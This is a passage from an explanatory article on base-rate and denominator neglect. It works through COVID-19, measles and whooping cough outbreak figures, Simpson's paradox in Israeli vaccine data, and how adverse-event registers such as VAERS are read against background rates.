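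Denominator neglect is reacting to a count without asking how many people it came from, as in "nine vaccinated people ended up in hospital!" It can happen without percentages or a second group. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Base Rate Fallacy* gives the example of an ice hockey team. In the first season, two of the ten players with helmets suffer head injuries, and so do six of the ten without. In the second season, all twenty wear helmets and four suffer head injuries. Injuries among helmeted players have doubled, but so has the number of helmeted players, and the team's total has fallen from eight to four.

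These errors can produce the same answer, so it is often hard to tell which one someone has made. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) studied a problem about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was green. Bayes' rule gives odds of (0.8/0.2) × (0.15/0.85), so the probability that it was green is 41%. The most common answer was 80%. People who gave this answer may have reversed the conditional, mistaking the chance that the witness says "green" when the cab is green for the chance that the cab is green when he says so. Or they may have ignored the mix of cabs.

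Another of Bar-Hillel's problems distinguishes between the two explanations, and it uses the same arithmetic as calculating the vaccinated share of patients. In the problem, 80% of young adults are married and 20% are single, and the suicide rate is three times as high among single people. Participants had to estimate how many of 100 suicides were single people. The odds are 3 × 20/80, or 0.75, so the answer is about 43. The most common answer was 75, which would be right if the two groups were the same size. The problem contains no 75% conditional probability that people could have reversed, so the error looks like base-rate neglect.

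### "I took it and I recovered"

A testimonial for a remedy usually leaves out how many people recover without it. Suppose 95% of people with some illness get better within a month if they do nothing. If 1,000 of them take a useless remedy, about 950 can truthfully say that they took it and recovered.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how little each of these reports is worth. Compare the claim that the remedy cures everyone with the claim that it does nothing. A recovery has a probability of 1 under the first claim and 0.95 under the second:

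likelihood ratio = 1 / 0.95 = 1.05

A listener who thought the two claims equally likely should move from 50% to about 51%. Even if we chose the patients at random, it would take 45 recoveries in a row to favour the perfect remedy by 10 to 1. For a more believable remedy, which raises the recovery rate from 95% to 97.5%, each recovery gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

A doctor who says "95% of my patients got better" has given a rate, but if 95% of similar patients get better without the treatment, that rate is no evidence that it works. Similarly, a support group may report that 80% of its recovered members had taken a supplement. If 80% of all its members took it, those who took it were no more likely to recover than those who didn't.

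Recovery is much better evidence that a remedy works when few people recover without it. If only 1% of untreated patients recovered, and the remedy was supposed to save half of those who took it, a randomly chosen patient who took it would be 50 times as likely to recover if it worked as claimed than if it did nothing. So we need to know how often equally ill people recover without the remedy. A patient who says her case was severe is making a relevant point, provided she can say how often severe cases clear up by themselves.

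### When can people ignore a base rate?

Researchers disagree about whether ignoring base rates is always a mistake. Bar-Hillel thought the people in her experiments were mistaken, and that they ignored the base rate because it seemed irrelevant to them. In one version of the cab problem, she kept the numbers but replaced the mix of cabs with a motor's history of breakdowns, and the witness with a testing device. The median answer changed to 40%, very close to the correct 41%. A motor's poor record seems to explain why it has broken down again, whereas the number of blue cabs in a city doesn't seem to explain an accident. Vaccination coverage may seem irrelevant in the same way, because most of the town being vaccinated didn't cause anyone to go to hospital.

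She also described cases when it is right to set a base rate aside. If we know the mix of cabs in the part of town where the accident happened, we should use that instead of the figure for the whole city. If the local mix is only an estimate, we should still give the citywide figure some weight. If we already know how often the witness is right when he says "green", the mix of cabs adds no information.

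The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen objected to calling such answers fallacies. Levi's memoir *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* (2008) explains that Cohen distinguished two kinds of probability. In the usual kind, which he named after Pascal, the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1. In the other, which he named after Francis Bacon, a claim gains support by surviving harder and harder tests, each controlling for another factor that might matter. With no evidence either way, a claim and its opposite both have a Baconian probability of zero. Cohen argued that psychologists sometimes marked people wrong by the first standard when the second was more appropriate, and sometimes interpreted their answers uncharitably. For instance, someone who answers "80%" to the cab problem may be judging the quality of the evidence about this particular cab.

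The psychologist Dawes (1999) thought Cohen's view made error impossible by definition, and maintained that base-rate neglect was "alive and well" in a debate among clinical psychologists about recovered memories. Levi gives a more generous account, in which Cohen accepted that people often reason badly but held that they have the underlying competence and make mistakes in processing the information.

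Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that researchers had "oversold" the fallacy. He reviewed the experiments and found that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that the amount depends on the task. He also argued that few tasks unambiguously fit the simple textbook calculation. A reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), found his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended Bayes' rule as a useful standard.

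In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, another reply to Koehler, the psychologist Gigerenzer describes facing the reference class problem while driving to an American consulate in Germany for an HIV test. He wanted to work out what a positive result would mean. He knew the infection rate among German men, but he also belonged to other groups with different rates. He also notes that psychologists usually judge their own results with significance tests, which ignore base rates. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he had gone further, arguing that most supposed errors of this kind don't violate probability theory, partly because many theorists apply probabilities only to frequencies, not to single cases.

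Most of these defences don't help Martin, because his claim is about how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people go into hospital, not about one cab or one patient. That is a question about frequencies on any view of probability. He needs to know the coverage to calculate the relative risk from his list of patients, so leaving it out is a mistake. Cohen's Baconian standard doesn't help him either, because counting patients without comparing the two groups hardly tests the vaccine. If Martin can't find out the coverage, he should conclude that he can't tell whether the vaccine works.

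He doesn't need it if another source, such as a trial, gives the risk in each group. Similarly, a nurse who wants to know whether a particular patient has had the vaccine should check the patient's record, which makes the town's 90% and the hospital's 47% irrelevant.

But Martin and Leila could reasonably disagree about which coverage figure to use. If all 19 patients were over 80, and 97% of people that age were vaccinated, the right estimate would be 97% effectiveness, not 90%. If the health department's records were missing many vaccinated people, the true effectiveness would be higher than the formula's estimate. If the records included people who had died or moved away, it could be lower.

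## Outbreak and hospital figures in which most patients were vaccinated

Martin's hospital is invented, but a very similar figure made headlines in the summer of 2021. An outbreak of COVID-19 followed a series of crowded July events that drew thousands of tourists to Provincetown, a resort in Barnstable County, Massachusetts. Brown, Vostok and colleagues (2021), in *Outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 Infections, Including COVID-19 Vaccine Breakthrough Infections*, counted 469 cases among Massachusetts residents who had been in the town. Of these, 346 (74%) were fully vaccinated, meaning they had completed their doses at least 14 days before exposure. Five of the 469 went into hospital, four of them fully vaccinated, and nobody died.

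### The missing base rate in Barnstable County

Brown and colleagues gave one coverage figure, which was that 69% of eligible Massachusetts residents were vaccinated. The screening formula compares the odds of vaccination among the patients with the odds in the population:

odds among patients = 346/123 = 2.81

odds in the state = 0.69/0.31 = 2.23

effectiveness = 1 − 2.81/2.23 = −26%

Taken literally, this means that vaccination raised the risk of infection by about a quarter. This calculation avoids Martin's mistake by using a base rate, but it uses the wrong one. The people at risk were those in the town's bars and guest houses, who were not a cross-section of Massachusetts. The organisers had marketed the events to adult men, and 85% of the patients were male.

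FactCheck.org's *Posts Misinterpret CDC's Provincetown COVID-19 Outbreak Report* (2021) notes that at least 85% of the town's own residents in every age group were fully vaccinated. But the population grows to about 60,000 in summer, and nobody knows how many of the visitors were vaccinated. The same 469 cases give very different answers depending on what we assume:

| Coverage among people exposed | Estimated effectiveness against infection |
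|---|---|
| 69% | −26% |
| 74% | 0% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 95% | 85% |

Brown and colleagues wrote that their data were "insufficient to draw conclusions" about effectiveness, and that vaccinated people will make up a larger share of cases as coverage rises. They also warned that they might have missed vaccinated people infected without symptoms. Finding more of them would have lowered the estimates in the table. On the other hand, people heard about this outbreak partly because so many of the patients were vaccinated, so it is a poor guide to outbreaks in general, just as Martin's uncle is a poor guide to vaccinated people.

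The hospital figure is weaker still, because it is based on only five patients. At 90% coverage, four vaccinated patients out of five would give an estimated effectiveness of 56% against hospitalisation. If one of those four had been unvaccinated, the estimate would have been 83%.

Comparing vaccines raises the same problem. People who had the one-dose Janssen vaccine made up 16% of the infections in vaccinated people but only 7% of vaccinated people in Massachusetts. These figures suggest that Janssen recipients were about two and a half times as likely to be infected as people who had the other vaccines, but only if vaccinated people in the Provincetown crowd had received Janssen about as often as vaccinated people statewide.

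Officials and defenders of the vaccines also cited figures that were easy to misread. Test samples from 127 vaccinated patients contained about as much virus as samples from 84 others, and the CDC cited this finding when it advised vaccinated people to wear masks indoors in places with high transmission. The comparison covers only infected people, so it does not show that vaccinated people in general are as likely to spread the virus, since fewer of them may catch it. FactCheck.org adds that these tests also detect genetic material from virus particles that can no longer infect anyone. Some experts thought the CDC was reading too much into the results.

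The same article reassures readers that, by late July, the CDC had received only 6,587 reports of vaccinated people who were hospitalized or died with an infection, out of more than 163 million vaccinated, or about 1 in 25,000. This is a proper rate, but it is hardly evidence for the vaccines until we compare it with the rate in unvaccinated people over the same months, as the article acknowledges.

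### How age hid the protection in Israel

The denominators missing for Massachusetts were available for Israel. The Israeli health ministry published counts of severe cases and deaths by vaccination status, and the biostatistician Jeffrey Morris analysed them in August and September 2021. Campbell's *COVID and Simpson's Paradox* describes Morris's August analysis of 515 people aged 12 or over who were severely ill with COVID-19, of whom 301 were vaccinated and 214 were not. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Coronavirus and Simpson's paradox*, quotes Morris as saying that both opponents of vaccination and people campaigning for a third dose were emphasising the vaccinated majority.

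About 80% of Israelis in this age range were vaccinated. Dividing severe cases by the size of each group gives 5.3 per 100,000 vaccinated people and 16.4 per 100,000 unvaccinated people, an effectiveness of 67%. But when Morris split the data by age, he found an effectiveness of 92% in people under 50 and 85% in those over 50. The overall figure is lower than both, which seems impossible.

The explanation is easier to follow in Morris's later analysis of deaths, where the effect is much larger. Morris (2021), in *What do new Israeli data say about effect of vaccines & boosters*, counted 667 deaths from COVID-19 between 10 August and 8 September. Of the people who died, 277 were unvaccinated, 307 had had two doses and 83 had had three, so 58% were vaccinated. He then divided the deaths by the average number of people in each group:

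- Unvaccinated: 277 deaths among 3,456,060 people, or 8.0 per 100,000
- Two doses: 307 deaths among 4,446,814 people, or 6.9 per 100,000
- Three doses: 83 deaths among 1,200,310 people, or 6.9 per 100,000

This takes full account of the base rate of vaccination, and the vaccine still seems to prevent only 14% of deaths, with no benefit from a third dose. Splitting the figures by age changes the picture completely. The table gives deaths per 100,000 people, with the number of deaths in brackets:

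| Age | Unvaccinated | Two doses | Three doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 164 (254) | 52 (298) | 10 (82) |
| 12 to 60 | 2.1 (23) | 0.2 (9) | 0.3 (1) |
| All ages | 8.0 (277) | 6.9 (307) | 6.9 (83) |

Among people over 60, two doses reduced the death rate by 68% and three doses by 94%. Among people aged 12 to 60, the reductions were 89% and 88%, though the 88% figure is based on a single death. The bottom row also includes children under 12, who were too young to be vaccinated. Morris assumed that none of them had died.

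The overall rates are so similar because the groups had very different ages. Of the 3.5 million unvaccinated people, 2.2 million were children under 12 and only about 155,000, or 4.5%, were over 60. Of the 1.2 million people with three doses, about two-thirds were over 60. Each overall rate is an average of the rates for older and younger people, weighted by how many of each the group contains:

unvaccinated: 4.5% × 163.6 + 95.5% × 0.7 = 8.0

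three doses: 67% × 10.1 + 33% × 0.3 = 6.9

(The 0.7 is the death rate for all unvaccinated people under 60, including the children.)

The death rate was low in the unvaccinated group because most of them were children, and in the three-dose group because the vaccine was protecting many old people. If people with three doses had died at the same rates as unvaccinated people their age, about 1,330 of them would have died instead of 83. Excluding children under 12 raises the estimated overall effectiveness from 14% to 69%.

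This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups weakens, hides or reverses a pattern that appears within each group. Some writers reserve the name for a complete reversal. *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* constructs such a reversal with simulated patients who have chronic lung disease. Three-quarters of the patients given flu vaccine have severe lung disease, compared with a quarter of the others. Vaccinated patients catch more chest infections than unvaccinated patients overall, but fewer within both the severe and the mild group. The paper calls this confounding by indication, because doctors are more likely to vaccinate patients already at greatest risk.

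Analysts have a good reason to split the data by age that doesn't depend on which answer they want. Age affects both whether people get vaccinated and whether they die, and a vaccine cannot change anybody's age. Splitting by something the vaccine does change would be a mistake. For example, comparing death rates only among hospital patients would leave out everyone whom the vaccine had kept out of hospital, and the vaccinated patients who remained might be unusually frail. *A multi-country analysis of COVID-19 hospitalizations by vaccination status* covered 83,163 hospital patients in 38 countries and found that the vaccinated patients were older on average and more often had several other illnesses.

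The screening formula works fairly well when the patients and the population are of similar age. The Hill's *COVID-19 vaccines work* reports that 257 vaccinated and 208 unvaccinated Israelis over 60 had severe COVID-19 on 25 August, in an age group that was about 90% vaccinated. With these figures, the formula gives an effectiveness of 86%.

### Iceland, and counts that flatter a vaccine

In the radio report *Planet Money Investigates The Base Rate Fallacy*, Aronczyk explained that fully vaccinated people accounted for 67% of Iceland's infections over a month in the summer of 2021, when 71% of the population was vaccinated. The epidemiologist Katrine Wallace told her that 6 in every 1,000 vaccinated people had caught COVID-19 over the previous six months, compared with 18 in every 1,000 unvaccinated people, who therefore had three times the risk.

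Infection rates present the evidence much more clearly than the share of cases, but the two sets of figures are inconsistent. If 71% of people were vaccinated and the rates were 6 per 1,000 among the vaccinated and 18 per 1,000 among the unvaccinated, vaccinated people would have made up 45% of the infections, not 67%. The rates cover six months, and many of the unvaccinated people counted must have caught the virus earlier, when fewer Icelanders were vaccinated, so the rates may make the vaccine look better than it was.

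It is also unclear which coverage figure to use with the 67%. If we use the 71% coverage for the whole population, the screening formula gives an effectiveness of only 17%. *Effect of booster vaccination against Delta and Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variants in Iceland* reports that 87% of adults were fully vaccinated between July and November, and using that figure gives an effectiveness of 70%. If most of the infected people were adults, the true effectiveness is probably closer to 70%, but we would need the infections by age to be sure.

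Combining hospital figures from months with different vaccine coverage can make a vaccine look much more effective than it is. Suppose a vaccine does nothing. In January, when 1% of the population has had it, 10,000 people go into hospital. In August, when 60% has had it, 2,000 do. We would expect 100 vaccinated patients in January and 1,200 in August. Over the two months, 10,700 of the 12,000 patients, or 89%, would be unvaccinated. An official could truthfully announce that figure, but comparing it with August's coverage would make the vaccine appear 92% effective.

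In a passage quoted in an online forum thread, *Early, but growing evidence vaccines less effective against Delta*, a writer defending the vaccines warned that a claim such as "99.9% of hospitalisations are unvaccinated" could make them look better than they were. An American total for the whole of 2021 would include the winter wave, when almost nobody in the United States had been vaccinated.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing people over the same days. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes how a team did this with the records of Clalit, a health organisation that insures 53% of Israelis. Every day from 20 December 2020 to 1 February 2021, the team paired each newly vaccinated person with an unvaccinated person who was similar in characteristics linked to both vaccination and infection, and followed both from that date. If the unvaccinated person later had the vaccine, the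 team stopped following the pair. A wave of infections would therefore hit both groups at the same time. One commenter on Gelman's post objected that so many older Israelis were vaccinated that the team would have had trouble finding unvaccinated matches for them, leaving the study disproportionately young. If so, its overall result would be less reliable for older people.

### What the critics had right

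Critics who said that the vaccines had become much worse at preventing infection were right. The Israeli health ministry estimated that from 20 June to 17 July 2021 vaccination was 39% effective against infection, 88% against hospitalisation and 91% against severe illness (Benmeleh, 2021). The ministry cautioned that differences in testing might have skewed the results. People who had understood "the vaccine works" to mean "vaccinated people won't catch it" had good reason to feel misled, but the 88% estimate was the relevant one for judging whether the vaccine would keep them out of hospital.

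Protection against severe illness had also weakened among older people. Morris found that two doses were about 70% effective in people over 60, compared with earlier estimates above 90%. He thought part of the drop was real and part came from the limits of the data.

In some countries, vaccinated people eventually had higher recorded infection rates than unvaccinated people. A Hungarian study, *Effectiveness and Waning of Protection With Different SARS-CoV-2 Primary and Booster Vaccines*, found 67.6 infections per 100,000 unvaccinated working-age people per day during the Delta wave. In the first four months after a second dose, the rates ranged from 5.2 to 38.3 depending on the vaccine. By six months they had risen above the unvaccinated rate. These rates are not adjusted for differences between the groups, so they don't show that an old vaccination makes infection more likely. But they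 are hard to reconcile with strong, lasting protection against infection.

*Does vaccination increase the probability of infection?* (2022), by the Icelandic critic Thorsteinn, reports that in the weeks after 20 December 2021 the infection rate grew elevenfold among adults with a booster and sevenfold among those with two doses, but only 2.6-fold among the unvaccinated. The risk for people with a booster, relative to the unvaccinated, had therefore risen about fourfold (11/2.6). This legitimate comparison suggests that the booster had suddenly become much less protective against infection, as might be expected when a new variant, Omicron, arrived. But growth figures alone do not show which group had the higher rate, so they cannot answer the question in the title. If boosted people had started at a fifth of the unvaccinated rate, a fourfold rise in relative risk would still have left them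 below it.

In *The Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccinations* (2023), Iceland's Directorate of Health denied accusations that it had altered its data on infections by vaccination status. It accepted that protection wanes after four to six months and recommended another booster for people at high risk.

### Biases that remain after adjusting for age

Even after splitting the data by age, Morris did not regard his estimates as definitive, in part because many unvaccinated Israelis had already had COVID-19 and had some immunity. He cites an estimate that 22% of unvaccinated people over 60 had been infected. The bias in this age group would be largest if past infection protected them completely. In that case, the death rate among the remaining unvaccinated people over 60 would have been 210 per 100,000 instead of 164, and the estimated effectiveness of two doses would rise from 68% to 75%.

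Other problems could have made the vaccine look more effective. The number of people with a third dose was rising quickly, and deaths come weeks after infection, so many of them had not had time to catch the virus after their booster and die of it. People who are already ill may also put off vaccination, an example of healthy-vaccinee bias. This bias works in the opposite direction to confounding by indication, and both can affect the same data. *Disease severity among hospitalized children during the COVID-19 pandemic in Israel* cites both as reasons to be cautious about its finding that vaccinated children were less severely ill, which is based on only 51 vaccinated patients.

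As in Germany, hospital counts may also include patients who are in hospital for something else but happen to be infected. Hansen (2024), in *Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes*, calculates how much this lowers the estimated effectiveness. He imagines a million vaccinated and a million unvaccinated people, and a vaccine that, like the original COVID-19 vaccines once Omicron was spreading, prevents severe illness much better than infection. It prevents only 20% of infections but 92% of hospital admissions caused by COVID-19:

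| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Apparent effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital because of COVID-19 | 160 | 2,000 | 92% |
| In hospital for another reason, but infected | 1,597 | 1,960 | 19% |
| All infected hospital patients | 1,757 | 3,960 | 56% |

Among patients in hospital for another reason, the comparison reflects only the vaccine's weak protection against infection. The effect on the estimate depends on how many people are in hospital for other reasons. Hansen assumed that 2% of the population were. With 0.1%, which he considers more realistic for a generally healthy population, the estimate would be 89%, close to the true figure.

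### Measles and whooping cough in 2024 and 2025

In May 2025, a traveller infectious with measles took an 11-hour flight to Denver and passed through the airport again the next day. Metz, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Measles Outbreak Associated with an Infectious Traveler*, traced nine infections among Colorado residents to this person. Four of the nine had received two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, four were unvaccinated, and one person's status was unknown.

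Two doses are supposed to be 97% effective. Leaving out the case with unknown vaccination status, half the patients were vaccinated. The screening formula then gives an effectiveness of 89% if 90% of the people exposed were vaccinated, 95% if 95% were, and 97% if 97% were. So the outbreak fits the official figure if nearly everyone exposed was vaccinated. Health officials assessed 74 of the 92 airline passengers on their contact list, but Metz and colleagues do not say how many of the 74 were vaccinated. Eight patients are also too few for a precise estimate.

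*What's Going On with the MMR Vaccine?*, published in the newsletter Popular Rationalism, originally contrasted the 44% of patients who were vaccinated with the vaccine's expected failure rate of about 6%, in a sentence the writer later withdrew. The comparison reverses a conditional probability, since the failure rate is the share of vaccinated people the vaccine doesn't protect, while the 44% is the share of patients who were vaccinated. According to the correction note, the article had warned from the start that the 44% was not a failure rate, because nobody knew how many people were exposed. But the article still uses the 44% to calculate an efficacy of only 91.3%. This is correct if about 90% of the people exposed were vaccinated, an assumption the article doesn't mention. At 97% coverage, the same calculation gives 97.5%.

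How doctors tested for measles also affected the count, as testing habits had in Germany. Two of the vaccinated patients tested negative on a swab from the nose and throat, and only a urine test detected the virus. With swabs alone, the investigators would have found two vaccinated patients out of seven instead of four out of nine.

The Colorado outbreak provides some evidence that the vaccine made measles milder. None of the five vaccinated patients, counting one more who caught it from another patient at home, went into hospital, but three of the four unvaccinated patients did. If vaccination made no difference to severity, the chance of all three hospital patients being unvaccinated would be about 5%. However, one of the three was a young child, and all the vaccinated patients were adults.

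Supporters of vaccination more often quote the large outbreak in Texas. The CDC reported that only six of the first 207 confirmed patients had a record of at least one dose. CIDRAP's *Two new reports highlight obstacles to containing US measles outbreaks* gives vaccination rates of 77% to 95% among local kindergarten children. If we treat the other 201 patients as unvaccinated, even the lowest of these rates implies that the vaccine is 99% effective. This estimate is probably too high, because measles spreads most easily where few people are vaccinated, so coverage among the people exposed was probably lower than in local kindergartens. A vaccine that is 97% effective would produce the same counts if about half the people exposed had been vaccinated.

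The 201 patients also include some whose vaccination status was unknown. Reports often combine "unvaccinated or unknown" into a single figure, which can mislead readers who remember only "unvaccinated". In New Mexico's 2025 outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak*, the combined figure was 86% of 99 patients, but only 58% were known to be unvaccinated and the status of the other 28% was unknown. The vaccinated share was probably between 14%, which assumes that none of the patients of unknown status were vaccinated, and 42%, which assumes that all of them were.

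Whooping cough provides a better example, because investigators in Alaska collected the missing base rate themselves. The state had been recording about 13 cases a year, but there were 679 between April 2024 and April 2025. The Alaska Section of Epidemiology (2025) compared 120 children who had caught whooping cough with 344 children who had not, known as controls:

| | Whooping cough | Controls |
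|---|---|---|
| Fully vaccinated | 51 (42.5%) | 245 (71.2%) |
| Not fully vaccinated | 69 (57.5%) | 99 (28.8%) |

The controls show how common vaccination was among children who could have fallen ill. The odds of full vaccination were 51/69, or 0.74, among the patients and 245/99, or 2.47, among the controls. One minus the ratio of these odds gives an effectiveness of 70%. This figure compares fully vaccinated children with all others, including those partly protected by some of their doses. When the investigators compared fully vaccinated children with only unvaccinated children, they estimated an effectiveness of 92.7%, with a margin of error from 86.8% to 95.9%.

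In the same year, *Investigation of a Whooping Cough Outbreak in Grand Traverse County, Michigan* found that 23 of 38 patients were fully vaccinated and 10 were unvaccinated. Without a comparison group, we can't tell which of these two groups had the lower risk. The fully vaccinated did if they outnumbered the unvaccinated by more than 2.3 to 1 among the people who could have caught the disease.

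## Case reports and registers of suspected side effects

The investigators in Alaska could check how many healthy children had received the whooping cough vaccine. People who look for side effects usually have no such comparison at first, only reports from patients and doctors who suspect that a vaccine or drug did harm. Some of these reports have uncovered real harms, but many others describe coincidences.

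### What a register can count

In the United States, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, collect reports in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can submit a report, as KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025) explains, and the system is meant to generate hypotheses, not to establish causes. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest* describes a register with different rules in Ontario, where the law requires certain health workers to report and patients may report voluntarily.

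When someone reports a death, a contractor asks the reporter or the patient's doctor for vaccination records, hospital notes, the death certificate and any autopsy report, according to an FDA staff review of December 2025 that Senator Ron Johnson (2026) published with one of his letters. SAN's *The FDA said 10 kids died from COVID vaccines* reports that the public version of VAERS leaves out these investigations. Someone who downloads the public data therefore sees what the reporters suspected but not what the follow-up found.

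A register covers only part of one cell in the two-by-two table, the people who had the vaccine and fell ill, because many people never report an illness. It does not count vaccinated people who stayed well or include any unvaccinated people. Publicity and rules can also increase reporting. Under the emergency authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines, vaccine providers had to report every death after vaccination, whatever they thought the cause was, so a suicide months later could enter the register.

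Johnson cites a study that found that less than 1% of adverse events after vaccination reached VAERS, and concludes that nobody knows how many people the COVID-19 vaccines injured or killed. VAERS can't supply that number, but multiplying the reported deaths by 100 would be a mistake, because people are much more likely to report a death than a sore arm.

Analysts can roughly compare vaccines by looking at what share of each vaccine's reports in a register mention a given side effect. If facial paralysis makes up 2% of the reports about a new vaccine and 1% of the reports about older ones, the new vaccine deserves a closer look. This method can fail when one vaccine dominates the register. Suppose 90% of all reports are about the new vaccine, and the analyst compares it with the whole register. Facial paralysis then makes up 1.9% of the comparison reports, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.05.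 Statisticians call this masking. Johnson reports that an FDA data-mining expert, Ana Szarfman, warned senior officials about masking in March 2021, and that a newer algorithm produced about 25 statistical signals that the old one had missed. If so, critics had a good reason to distrust officials who said they saw no signals. However, each signal was still a hypothesis, because unusual reporting can also raise a side effect's share of reports.

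### How many coincidences to expect

Suppose 10 million people have a vaccine, and a disease affects 10 in every 100,000 people a year whether or not they are vaccinated. That is the disease's background rate. The number of vaccinated people who will fall ill within 42 days by coincidence is:

10,000,000 × 10/100,000 × 42/365 = 115

Each of the 115 could truthfully say they were healthy until they had the vaccine, and a newspaper could interview a different one every day for almost four months.

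Black and colleagues published calculations of this kind in the *Lancet* in 2009, as countries prepared to vaccinate against swine flu. For every 10 million people vaccinated in the United Kingdom, they expected about 22 coincidental cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and 6 sudden deaths within six weeks. For every million pregnant women vaccinated, they expected 397 miscarriages within a day. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* used the same approach. Health officials were particularly worried about Guillain-Barré syndrome because a swine flu vaccine had raised the risk of it in 1976 (*Safety of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Taiwan*). For Ontario's campaign, Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, estimated both the coincidental cases and the extra cases to expect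 if the new vaccine had the same effect as the 1976 one. Officials can compare the number of reported cases with both estimates.

Johnson argues in his letter that the raw number of VAERS reports should have raised the alarm, citing 39,077 deaths worldwide, of which 9,329 came within two days of vaccination. Manufacturers had distributed about 7 billion doses of the three vaccines covered by the FDA review. Suppose people received 5 billion of them and died at a rate of 4 per 1,000 a year, roughly half the world average. About 110,000 would have died within two days of a dose by coincidence. The 9,329 reports are far below that, so they are not evidence of an excess, but the register clearly missed most of the deaths, so they are not evidence of safety either.

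We would also expect reports to cluster in the first two days, because a family is more likely to think of the vaccine if someone dies the next day than if they die five weeks later.

Comparing counts with background rates can also raise false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* found that simple comparisons missed fewer than 10% of real effects, but in some scenarios flagged up to 100% of harmless vaccine–disease pairs. Background rates vary with age and sex and depend on how researchers count cases. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the background rate around visits to a doctor, reduced false alarms to about 50% of harmless pairs.

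Incomplete reporting causes the opposite error. If the vaccine in the first example doubled the risk, there would be 230 cases within 42 days. If doctors reported half of them, the register would contain 115, the number expected from a harmless vaccine with complete reporting. Something similar happened with the first rotavirus vaccine.

### From a few reports to a confirmed harm

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and American doctors began vaccinating against it with RotaShield in 1998. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 given a placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference in rates could easily have been due to chance.

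By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, 12 of them in infants who fell ill within a week of a dose. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by then, and the CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur within a week of a dose by coincidence. The number of reports was therefore no higher than chance would produce. But the CDC knew that doctors did not report every case, and most of the reports followed the first dose, which coincidence would not explain. The CDC suspended its recommendation and started controlled studies.

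Murphy and colleagues (2001) compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. The risk was about 22 times higher between 3 and 14 days after the first dose of the rotavirus vaccine. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and later estimates were closer to 1 in 10,000. The manufacturer had already withdrawn the vaccine in October 1999. An official who relied only on the background calculation would have missed this harm.

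Narcolepsy cases after Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine, followed a similar course. More than 30 million people in Europe received the vaccine, according to *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines*. In the summer of 2010, doctors in Sweden and Finland noticed an unusual number of children and teenagers with narcolepsy, which causes sudden attacks of sleep. Nohynek and colleagues (2012) then used Finnish records to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated young people. The rate of narcolepsy was 9 cases per 100,000 people a year among the vaccinated and 0.7 among the unvaccinated, and the researchers estimated one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19. Publicity could have distorted the comparison by prompting parents of vaccinated children to see a doctor sooner, so the main analysis covered only the period up to August 2010, when the suspected link became news.

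In early 2021, European doctors saw patients who had developed blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, soon after receiving the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. The patients also had too few platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form. Either condition alone has many causes, but the combination is so rare that a handful of cases stood out. Laboratories found that the patients had antibodies that activated their platelets, which suggested how the vaccine might cause the clots. Pottegård and colleagues (2021) followed about 280,000 vaccinated people in Denmark and Norway and found roughly 20 times the expected rate of clots in the brain's veins, or 2.5 extra cases per 100,000 people.

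The Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which like AstraZeneca's uses a modified adenovirus, had the same side effect, clotting with low platelets. American officials recommended pausing its use on 13 April 2021 after six reports. By March 2022 the CDC had confirmed 60 cases, about 3 per million doses, and nine of them were fatal.

In all three episodes, somebody took a few cases seriously before anyone knew the rate. A critic who says health agencies should listen to such reports has good precedents. But people remember these episodes because of how they turned out. Thousands of other suspicions did not lead to a confirmed harm, so these successes don't show that the next report will.

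### What readers made of "a small number"

During the pause, the CDC wrote on its web page that there had been "a small number of reports" of clots, without giving the number. Mishra and Dexter (2024, *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*) showed the text to two groups of unvaccinated Americans and asked them to guess the number. The first group included only people with neutral or negative views of COVID-19 vaccines.

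| | Neutral or negative group (271 people) | Other group (286 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed 100 or more cases | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| Guessed 10 or more deaths | 64.9% | 44.8% |
| Found the text clear and easy to read | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Less confident in this vaccine's safety | 46.9% | 48.6% |

The actual number was six. Most readers knew why officials had paused the vaccine, and most said the text was clear, so the large guesses do not seem to come from a general failure to understand it. Someone who hears that the government has stopped a national vaccination programme could reasonably suppose that it had more than six reports.

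The respondents were volunteers from an online survey site and don't represent all Americans. Mishra and Dexter also didn't show a comparison group the actual number, so we can't tell from the survey whether "six" would have preserved confidence. The denominator was missing too. About 7 million people had had the vaccine, so six reports meant a little under one per million, though the eventual rate was higher.

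### When one patient is enough

Researchers usually need groups to show that a treatment causes harm, but sometimes a single patient will do. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, list four situations in which this can happen:

- Doctors find the drug, or a substance the body made from it, deposited in the damaged tissue. An example is a kidney stone made of the drug.
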